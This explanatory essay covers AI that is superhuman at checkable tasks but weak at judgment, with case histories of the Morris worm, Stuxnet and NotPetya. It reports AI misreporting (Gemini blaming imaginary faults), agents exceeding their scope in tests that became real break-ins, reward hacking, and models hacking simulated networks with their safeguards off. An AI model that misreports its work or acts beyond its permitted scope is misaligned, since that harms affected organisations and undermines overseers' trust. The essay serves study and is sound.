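# The dangers of an AI that is superhuman at checkable skills but weak at open-ended judgment

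## What it means for an AI to be strong at checkable skills and weak at judgment

A lopsided AI performs far above human level on checkable tasks and well below skilled people on tasks that call for open-ended judgment. A task is checkable if a program can test the result quickly and with little computation. Examples are writing code that must pass a set of tests and writing an exploit, an attack that uses a flaw in software, since a program can test whether the exploit gets in. Open-ended judgment covers decisions for which no automatic test exists, including which goals to pursue, which actions are allowed, which evidence to believe and when to stop.

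An AI that could break into most computers, but could not judge which ones it was allowed to touch, might depend on people for direction and so be easier to control. It might also do great damage that nobody had planned. This lopsided AI is hypothetical, and the AI models of late 2026 match it on some points and contradict it on others.

The wider phenomenon is called jaggedness, which means unevenness in an AI's abilities compared with the human pattern. The comparison matters because people's abilities are uneven too. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and as jagged only to the extent that they depart from it.

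### How training produces the profile

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, first learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning on checkable results. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model makes many attempts, which differ because its output is partly random. Another program runs each repaired version through a set of tests and scores it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This repeats over many tasks, and no person has to look at any of the attempts.

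Skill therefore grows fastest where scoring is quick and easy. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in the 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that mathematics and coding have moved so quickly because developers with a good reward signal can keep running the training process. Business strategy offers no such signal, because the results arrive years later and depend on many other things. In three years, a one-minute test can score more than one and a half million attempts on a single machine, while a company might learn whether one strategy worked.

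Training also ignores whatever the score doesn't measure. If the tests pass, the attempt counts as a success, even if the model deleted someone else's file along the way. An attempt that passes the tests by a trick also counts, a problem called reward hacking. Developers can penalize deleting files, but only after someone has thought of the problem and written a check for it.

It is less certain how much of the unevenness comes from this kind of training. Morris and colleagues suggest only that it may increase jaggedness, and recommend that developers measure the effect. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that progress concentrates wherever training data and measures of success are plentiful. People write down what they concluded but seldom how they noticed they were going wrong, so a model trained on text gets few examples of how people catch their mistakes.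 They propose collecting new data, such as recordings of people thinking aloud as they work. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. Developers could fill much of the gap by collecting data if missing data is the main cause, but if the main cause is that training favors skills that are easy to score, judgment will improve only where somebody finds a way to score it.

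### Four parts of judgment

Open-ended judgment is too broad a concept to apply usefully to real cases, so it helps to divide it into choosing an aim, recognizing what is in scope, understanding the situation correctly, and knowing when to stop. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Choosing an aim means deciding what is worth doing. A person usually supplies the overall goal, but a long task leaves the AI to choose many smaller goals. Toner describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop for staff, choosing the stock and setting the prices. After staff asked for tungsten cubes, Claude began stocking metal objects and sold them at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

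An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Its scope is the set of systems, people and methods it is permitted to touch or use for that task. Much of the information needed to judge scope exists only in people's heads, and no one can paste it all into a prompt. Toner gives the example of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown. The work is not especially intellectual, but it requires knowing which guidance documents are out of date, when a case needs an exception and who can approve it. Misjudged scope also turned several tests of AI agents in 2026 into break-ins at real companies.

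Reading the situation means working out what is going on. In the AI Village, a public project that gives AI agents a computer and a goal, Google's Gemini tried to sell merchandise and then wrote a blog post about technical faults it said had held it back, including an unresponsive publish button. According to an editor's note, all but one of the faults were imaginary, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

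Knowing when to stop means neither persisting too long nor giving up too soon. Mineault and colleagues asked several leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but the positions they supplied were most often impossible, such as one in which it was White's turn to move while Black was already in check. Although the task was checkable and the coding agent had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error, it kept inventing positions after repeated failures instead of using the library.

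### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose an index of jaggedness that works in two steps. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is the model's distance from the human average, counted in standard deviations. To keep one extreme result from swamping the rest, the method cuts z off at a limit, for instance 3 in either direction. The index J is then the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

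J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, has an index of 0.

The paper calculates the index for two Google models. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. These two results, 1.99 and −1.02, are each about 1.5 from their mean, so the index is 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so its index is 0.91. It was better at both tasks and also smoother, because it had gained more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

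The paper presents its two tasks only as an illustration of the method, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 should not be taken as a measurement of how AI is changing. The example also has little to do with judgment, since a program can check the answers to both tests. And the cut-off hides the kind of system at issue here. An AI ten standard deviations above people at writing exploits and one below them at judging scope would get an index of 2, the same as if it were only three above them at writing exploits.

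### Strength: an attack on a signature scheme

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message comes from its sender. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years, and it had reached the third round of a selection run by the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledges the weakness.

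HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, and Mythos Preview found one. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to about 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no one had yet put HAWK into use. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The model could test its result by running the whole attack and checking whether it recovered the key.

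Anthropic described a companion project that went less smoothly, in which Mythos Preview attacked a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. The model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. But the attack requires an impossibly large number of encrypted messages, so nobody can test it by running it. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

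The AES project also needed people to keep the model working toward its goal. The first runs, which had no human direction, produced nothing and ended with messages that the cipher was too hard. After a researcher told it to continue, the model looked for easy attacks, and the next morning it proposed switching to a different cipher. The researcher refused both times. In the three days before the main idea appeared, the only human input was three short prompts, one of them plain encouragement.

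AI models have become similarly skilled at breaking into computers. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that both OpenAI models solved a simulated company network in which the testers had not planted a way in. The models' safeguards against misuse were switched off.

### Weakness: choosing between research proposals

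*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a decision that has no automatic check. An AI model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

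Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and none of the others was clearly distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% with brief reasoning to 60% at maximum effort. Some of the errors look crude. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

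TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong about which project will succeed. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering, hardly better than chance. This makes the test weaker evidence about the models' judgment. It also shows why such judgment is hard to train, since a training process has no reliable answer to reward if experts cannot agree on one.

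In the same field, AI can outperform people once a score exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) out of small models, and used public benchmarks to measure whether the fixes worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help. People still chose the ten faults and the benchmarks. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) divides the work in a similar way, with AI taking the tasks where a number has to go up and people deciding which numbers are worth raising. The comparison with TASTE is imperfect because Chen's agents could try things out and the models in TASTE could only read,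 although being able to try things out and see a score is a large part of what makes a task checkable.

Studies in other fields also find that AI judgment lags, but they differ on where. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientists in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The two studies use different measures, and *IdeaTaste* gives no credit for a good idea that nobody happened to pursue.

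AI models have also fallen short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it closely matches the profile of strong checkable skills and weak judgment.

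### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner gives four reasons to expect it to. First, some tasks are harder to verify than others. Second, some tasks come with their context written down, as in a code base, while others depend on unwritten knowledge. Third, everyone in a laboratory may want the AI to succeed, but in settings such as warfare, opponents work to make it fail. Fourth, some work is physical or goes better with physical experience. Only the difference in verification concerns training directly. The need for unwritten context matters most for scope, as the grant manager's job illustrates. Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive matters even if AI ends up better than people at everything, and she does not claim that any of these barriers is permanent.

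She also sets out the opposing view. Many people expect AI to become good enough at AI research to fix its own weaknesses, after which the unevenness would disappear. That had not happened by the autumn of 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes, on early evidence, that it can't. But some specific weaknesses have disappeared very quickly. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, when it came out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserves its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

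Models have also improved at part of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the experts' score with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Its estimated advantage in computing was 2.3 times (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), and the leading models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This contradicts the assumption of a lopsided AI for one component of judgment, choosing what to try next. But TasteVal supplies the problem and scores the outcome, and a game in ARC-AGI-3 has a definite end. Both gains came where a score was available, which fits the account of training given above. It remains unclear whether anyone can devise a score for choosing the problem.

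Mineault and colleagues give a reason to doubt models' ability on long tasks. They measure a task's length by how long a person would need, and compare the length that a model completes half the time with the length it completes 80% of the time. The 50% length grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos, a factor of 240. The 80% length stayed at about 0.2 times the 50% length. For people the ratio is 0.04, because their success rate falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues infer that models now make fewer mistakes per step but have not become much better at recovering from them.

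The newest models have become better at staying within the scope of a request, though from a low base. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Mowshowitz, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a workplace benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz doubts that the benchmark measures the right thing, and reports that the model often does more than its users asked for.

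## The Morris worm of 1988

A program with no intelligence can still do great damage through poor judgment about scope or when to stop, because its author has to make those decisions in advance. The Morris worm, an early example, spread across the internet on the night of 2 November 1988 and left many computers unusable, although it contained no instructions to damage anything. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote this one.

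In 1988, the internet connected about 60,000 computers, mainly at universities, government laboratories and military sites, and researchers used it mostly for email. Nobody was in charge of the whole network. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, each site looked after its own security, often through a researcher who managed the computers part-time.

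Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), the federal appeals court's opinion in his criminal case. He designed the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it. It got into machines by exploiting errors in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. Morris released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell.

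Morris's motive is less certain than the court's account suggests. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) objected that people were assuming the program had a harmless purpose without any statement from its author. Morris also declined to speak to a commission that Cornell set up. The commission could only guess at his motive, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, and one guess was that he had been too absorbed in his creation to consider its purpose or effects.

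The worm reached Stanford by 9 p.m. Shortly before midnight it got into a machine at the University of Utah, where within the hour about 100 processes were waiting to run. Such a machine normally had fewer than 10 waiting at night. Princeton's main computer crashed after its number of waiting processes reached 68. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, found the machines there so overloaded the next morning that he couldn't read his email, which included a warning about the worm. He took the overload for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

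Almost all the harm was lost computing time and staff time. The worm did not delete or alter files, and it used the passwords it guessed only to get into more machines. Experts told the GAO that, with a few changes, the program could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks.

### The one-in-seven rule

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each new copy check whether the machine already held one and quit if it did. But defenders could then easily stop the worm by setting up their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made about one copy in seven stay regardless of the answer.

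If 70 copies arrive at an already infected machine, about 10 stay, and if 700 arrive, about 100 stay. The rule slows the build-up to a seventh of what it would be without the check but sets no upper limit, so the load keeps rising as long as copies keep arriving.

According to the court, the worm copied itself at every seventh "yes". Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked from the reconstructed code and describes a random choice, in which each copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. The average is the same under both rules, but with a random choice, 70 arrivals would leave 10 copies, give or take about three.

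Morris was also counting on restarts. A copy disappeared when its machine shut down, which typically happened every week or two. If r copies arrive each day and the machine restarts every T days, the number that have built up by the time of the restart is about

r × T / 7

With five arrivals a day and a restart every two weeks, 10 copies would accumulate. Morris's safeguards might have been adequate at that rate. But a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts, all from Cornell, in about seven and a half hours, or about 720 a day. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies would have remained by morning and 1,440 after two weeks at that rate, though the machine would have stopped working long before then.

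The arrival rate was so high partly because the copies that stayed went on to infect other machines. If each copy sends out seven new ones in some period, all to machines already infected, on average one of the seven stays, so the total number of copies doubles in that period. With a rule of one in 70, the number would still have doubled, but it would have taken about seven times as long. Growth could slow only when machines became too overloaded to run the worm, or when people removed it.

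The other six in seven copies did not always quit either. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two of the MIT programmers who took the worm apart, describes several errors in the check. When several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, all but one could fail the check and become permanent. On a slow machine the check could time out, and the copy then stayed, so copies became less likely to quit as they overloaded a machine. Even a copy that was set to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first.

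Spafford considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis emphasized the errors in the check more. Which cause mattered more affects what the case illustrates, because the errors were ordinary bugs and the rule was a deliberate choice based on a wrong estimate. Even without the bugs, copies would have accumulated under the rule, and the high rate of reinfection made both problems worse.

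### Technical skill and the misjudged rate

Spafford judged the worm's code mediocre, with functions that received the wrong number of inputs and sections that could never run. The most polished part, a routine for testing passwords that was nine times faster than the standard one, seemed to be someone else's work. Still, he saw considerable knowledge of networks in the program, and some clever design. The Cornell commission concluded that the worm was not the creation of a genius, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when exceptional skill is combined with poor judgment, but it shows that fairly ordinary skill was enough to disrupt most of the major research centers in the United States.

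Spafford thought Morris most obviously lacked an understanding of how the program would spread and how much load it would create. He inferred that Morris had misunderstood this rather than not cared, since a person who didn't care would hardly have built in a way to limit the number of copies. But the delay before a copy quit let several run together for a time, which helped the worm spread, so Morris evidently accepted some extra load. In his later paper, Spafford thought it possible that Morris had meant to clog the network. The appeal court, writing after a trial, accepted that Morris had underestimated how often copies would meet.

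Morris could also test the break-in methods more easily than the rate of spread. Breaking in was a checkable task, and Eichin and Rochlis report that email logs at Cornell record trials of one method from 19 to 28 October. The rate of spread depended on thousands of machines, how they were connected and how many copies were already running, and the most direct way to measure it was to release the worm. Morris could have run a trial on a few isolated machines, which would probably have exposed the errors in the check but not the rate across the whole internet.

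Morris could also have learned from an earlier experiment. Around 1980, researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory built worms to do useful work across a network, and they lost control of some of them during tests. Given that risk, a cautious author would have added a fixed limit, such as a date after which every copy quit. Morris's worm had no such limit, though some later state-built cyberweapons did.

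The mistake also defeated Morris's plan to keep the worm hidden. He had disguised its name and deleted its files, but administrators noticed it within hours because their machines had become extremely slow.

### A warning that came too late

Morris soon realized that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, and phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. He listed three steps for stopping the worm and ended by saying he hoped it was all a hoax.

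Defenders badly needed the message because one of its steps dealt with a flaw that, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, nobody fighting the worm had found yet. A programmer at Berkeley worked out the flaw at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the email until the crisis was over, so others had to rediscover the flaw that evening.

Sudduth's message got stuck at a computer that relayed email between networks but was offline for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at about 26 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show the message reaching MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, more than 50 hours after he sent it. By then most sites had removed the worm.

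Many sites had made the delay worse by shutting down email as soon as they learned that the worm used it to spread. The shutdown gave little protection, because the worm had other ways in, and it cut the sites off from instructions for fixing their machines. According to a notice at MIT's Media Lab, email would stay off until somebody found a way to kill the worm and to tell everyone how without using email.

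Spafford found no mechanism in the code for halting the worm's spread, and Morris had no way to send commands to the copies already running. The closest thing to a way of stopping it was for machines to answer a false "yes" when a new copy checked whether they were already infected. If enough machines had done this, new copies would have quit on arrival. Morris had included the one-in-seven rule to keep others from stopping the worm this way, but the rule also made it hard for him to stop it.

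People therefore had to stop it one machine at a time. Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within about 12 hours, and staff at Purdue found that creating a directory with a certain name kept the worm out. Most of this work went through personal contacts, because no organization was responsible for coordinating it. Network monitors were still recording attempts by leftover copies to spread in early December. After the worm and another break-in later that November, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

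### How many machines the worm infected

Accounts of the worm usually put the number of infected machines at 6,000. The figure grew out of television interviews at MIT on the evening after the release. People there mentioned that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some then stated that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

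MIT's share was a poor guide to other places, since the worm could run on only two kinds of computer. At one center of the research institute SRI, it infected between a third and a half of more than 120 machines. Ohio State University had no infections because its machines were of other kinds. Nobody made an official count of infected machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000, which the GAO reported alongside the usual figure. Spafford's later estimate of less than 5% of machines, or fewer than 3,000, agrees with that. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) gives only "hundreds or thousands".

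The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. The $100,000 figure is too low, since two government laboratories alone, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000.

### Liability for damage he did not intend

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The relevant part of the act applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused losses of at least $1,000 by damaging information or preventing others from using the machines. Morris argued on appeal that the government also had to prove he intended the loss.

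The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law stated the mental requirement twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In the 1986 version, Congress stated it only once, next to the access, and the court concluded that only the access had to be intentional. Morris's mistaken estimate was no defense. Under this reading, people who deliberately send a program into other people's computers are responsible for the damage even if they sincerely tried to limit it. The rule is harder to apply when nobody meant the program to break in, as with some of the AI agents of 2026.

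Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, because he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could send email to other machines. The court replied that he had used a bug in the email program to enter computers where he had no account, rather than using the program to send email, and that the worm had guessed other people's passwords. It upheld the conviction, so his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

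## Stuxnet and NotPetya, two state cyberweapons with different limits

Stuxnet and NotPetya were self-spreading cyberweapons widely believed to be the work of governments. Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and NotPetya targeted Ukraine in June 2017. Both took much more skill to build than the Morris worm, and both spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet did little harm outside Iran because it checked what equipment it had reached before damaging anything. NotPetya damaged computers without checking whose they were, and it disabled companies and hospitals around the world.

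### How Stuxnet recognized its target

Iran's Natanz plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, grouped into cascades of 164, whose rotors spun at 63,000 revolutions a minute. Industrial controllers, small computers that run machinery, operated the valves and set the speeds. To break the centrifuges through software, an attacker had to change the code on those controllers. Engineers load that code from Windows computers, which often aren't connected to the internet.

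Stuxnet first copied itself from one Windows computer to another in search of those with the Siemens software for programming controllers. It then compared the equipment it found with a description of the target, and changed the controllers' code only if the two matched. Symantec, a computer security company that published a dossier on Stuxnet in 2011, calls this comparison fingerprinting. On an office computer, or at a factory with different equipment, the program could spread further but did not sabotage anything.

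The check replaced a human judgment about whether this was the right plant with something a program could test. That took a lot of preparation. Symantec reasoned that Stuxnet's makers needed the plant's design documents, perhaps stolen by an insider, and a copy of the equipment for testing. It estimated that the work might have taken five to ten main developers six months, with many others in support. Langner argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the test equipment must have included a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently.

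Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, also found limits on the damage at Natanz itself. About once a month, the later version of Stuxnet either ran the rotors a third too fast for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again. It left the plant's protection system running, although its makers already had code that could interfere with that system. Langner concluded that the makers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but preferred to shorten the machines' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. He estimated that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, so much of the restraint probably served secrecy.

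### How far Stuxnet spread

The makers also limited how Stuxnet spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. The program moved only between computers that shared a local network or exchanged files on USB sticks. The makers set copies to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

Stuxnet still spread widely. Symantec began monitoring traffic between infected computers and the attackers' servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, and roughly 40,000 were elsewhere. The true number was higher, since Symantec could see only computers that could contact the servers.

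None of the three limits capped the total number of infections before the end date. If each infected computer passed Stuxnet to three others, the tenth round alone would infect 3¹⁰, or 59,049, computers. Like Morris's one-in-seven rule, the limit per USB stick slowed the growth without stopping it. Researchers found Stuxnet two years before the end date.

The limit to local networks failed because those networks extended far beyond a single site. Langner thinks that contractors who worked at Natanz carried Stuxnet on their laptops to other clients, whose own contractors carried it further. Private connections between a company's offices then took it across continents. Symantec's data fit this account, since the company traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organizations that all had a presence in Iran. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet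 escape from Natanz through an engineer's laptop, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spreads.

The makers probably expected some of this. Infected computers reported their names and addresses to the attackers' servers, so the makers could see the program reaching companies that had nothing to do with uranium. Symantec suggested that they may have accepted such infections as a side effect of reaching a plant that was off the internet.

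Stuxnet's makers also chose to loosen the limits on its spread over time, though they kept the check on its target. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, describe an older version that was already in circulation in November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software. The versions of 2009 and 2010 had several more ways to spread. Langner attributes the change to the loss of a trusted person who could carry the program into the plant. He also suspects that different people had taken charge and cared less about discovery.

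The makers could not have called off the sabotage either. They could send updates through their servers, but the computers that mattered most were unlikely to have an internet connection, so everything needed for the attack had to be in the program from the start. According to Langner, Stuxnet had no means of disabling its code on a controller once installed. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connections to the servers, and the makers lost what control they had. Like Morris, they had to decide in advance what the program would do, but they put far more work into those decisions.

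### Discovery and the disputed effect on the centrifuges

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Researchers at first treated it as a new way of infecting Windows computers. Symantec did not report until 6 August that it could alter the code on industrial controllers and hide the change. By then Stuxnet had been circulating for at least a year. Somebody had submitted the early version to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, in 2007, but nobody recognized it for about six years.

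What Stuxnet achieved is less clear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but this was more than the analysts expected. They considered Stuxnet a possible cause but did not claim to have proved it.

Langner notes that outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. Yet he estimates that the program set Iran back by two years, which assumes that it worked. He accepts that it did not destroy a large share of the centrifuges or greatly reduce enriched uranium output. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could replace 1,000 without much trouble.

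No government has formally taken responsibility for Stuxnet. Langner named the US Department of Energy and the CIA as suspects, because both have the job of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Senior officials later described the operation to a New York Times reporter, and Langner took their eagerness to talk as a sign that its creators did not see it as a failure.

### How an attack on Ukraine reached the rest of the world

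NotPetya reached its first victims through M.E.Doc, a popular program that companies in Ukraine use to send tax information to the government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, altered the program's updates in April, May and June 2017. On 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, they spread NotPetya through the altered updates for a little over three hours. It encrypted files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock them, but the demand was a ruse, since the attackers could not recover the files even if a victim paid.

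A foreign company could be exposed because it paid taxes in Ukraine. Once NotPetya was on one computer, it scanned for others on the same network and got into them using stolen login details, among other methods. A multinational's network might connect an office in Ukraine to offices and warehouses on other continents, and some networks were also linked to those of other organizations. Heritage Valley, a group of two hospitals and dozens of clinics in Pennsylvania, was infected through a connection to another infected organization. Its first computer was infected at 7:23 a.m. local time, about two hours after NotPetya's delivery in Ukraine began. The group lost access to systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week.

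The largest losses reported by companies or prosecutors fell on big firms. Maersk (2017), the Danish shipping group, told investors that NotPetya had come in through Ukrainian tax software and that it expected to lose $200 million to $300 million. It had to shut down several systems and serve customers by hand, but it kept control of its ships. It later narrowed the estimate to $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. The indictment puts the cost to FedEx, whose subsidiary TNT Express was hit, at about $400 million. It also lists more than $500 million for an unnamed large American drug maker. The description fits Merck, one of the best-known victims.

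NotPetya's worldwide damage is usually estimated at $10 billion. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), a US national laboratory's study of the attack on Maersk, repeats that figure, along with a count of at least 65 affected countries. The White House publicly said only "billions of dollars." Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker lost about $1.2 billion in total, so most of the $10 billion comes from estimates of other victims' losses.

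It is also unclear how much of the harm fell on Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET as saying that Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage. But 80% of the $10 billion would be $8 billion, or roughly 7% of Ukraine's GDP in 2017, which seems too high. The 80% makes more sense as a share of infected computers than of the cost.

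NotPetya also hit Russia. Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company, reported an attack on its servers the same day, but said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil.

The British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the White House did the same a few hours later, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". The Kremlin denied involvement (Fortune, 2018). In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six GRU officers and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The indictment is far more detailed than the 2018 statements, but its claims have not been proven at trial.

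### Misjudgment or indifference

NotPetya's makers may have underestimated how far it would spread, or they may not have cared. The design suggests they may have misjudged it. The attack started in Ukrainian tax software, on the eve of a Ukrainian holiday, and the program then searched whatever network it was on. Its makers may have pictured those networks as confined to Ukraine, when some were global. Stuxnet's limit to local networks had failed in much the same way. The damage to Rosneft also suggests a mistake, since Russian officers had little reason to attack their own state's oil company.

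The case that the officers were indifferent to whom NotPetya hit rests on what they could have found out and done. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the altered update of April 2017 collected the official registration numbers of organizations that used the tax software. The officers received the numbers on 27 June, when they redirected the update traffic to their own server, so they may have had little time to study them before NotPetya went out. But they could look up each organization's name from its number, and in principle they could have used the numbers to exclude some organizations. The indictment mentions no attempt to do this. The officers also gave NotPetya several ways to spread between computers, so they plainly wanted it to go beyond the first victims.

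NotPetya's creators also had the skill to restrict it to a list of permitted victims. The same unit had allegedly cut the power in part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016, with a program written specifically for the switches and circuit breakers of electrical substations. Another of its programs could be set to start destroying files at an exact date and time.

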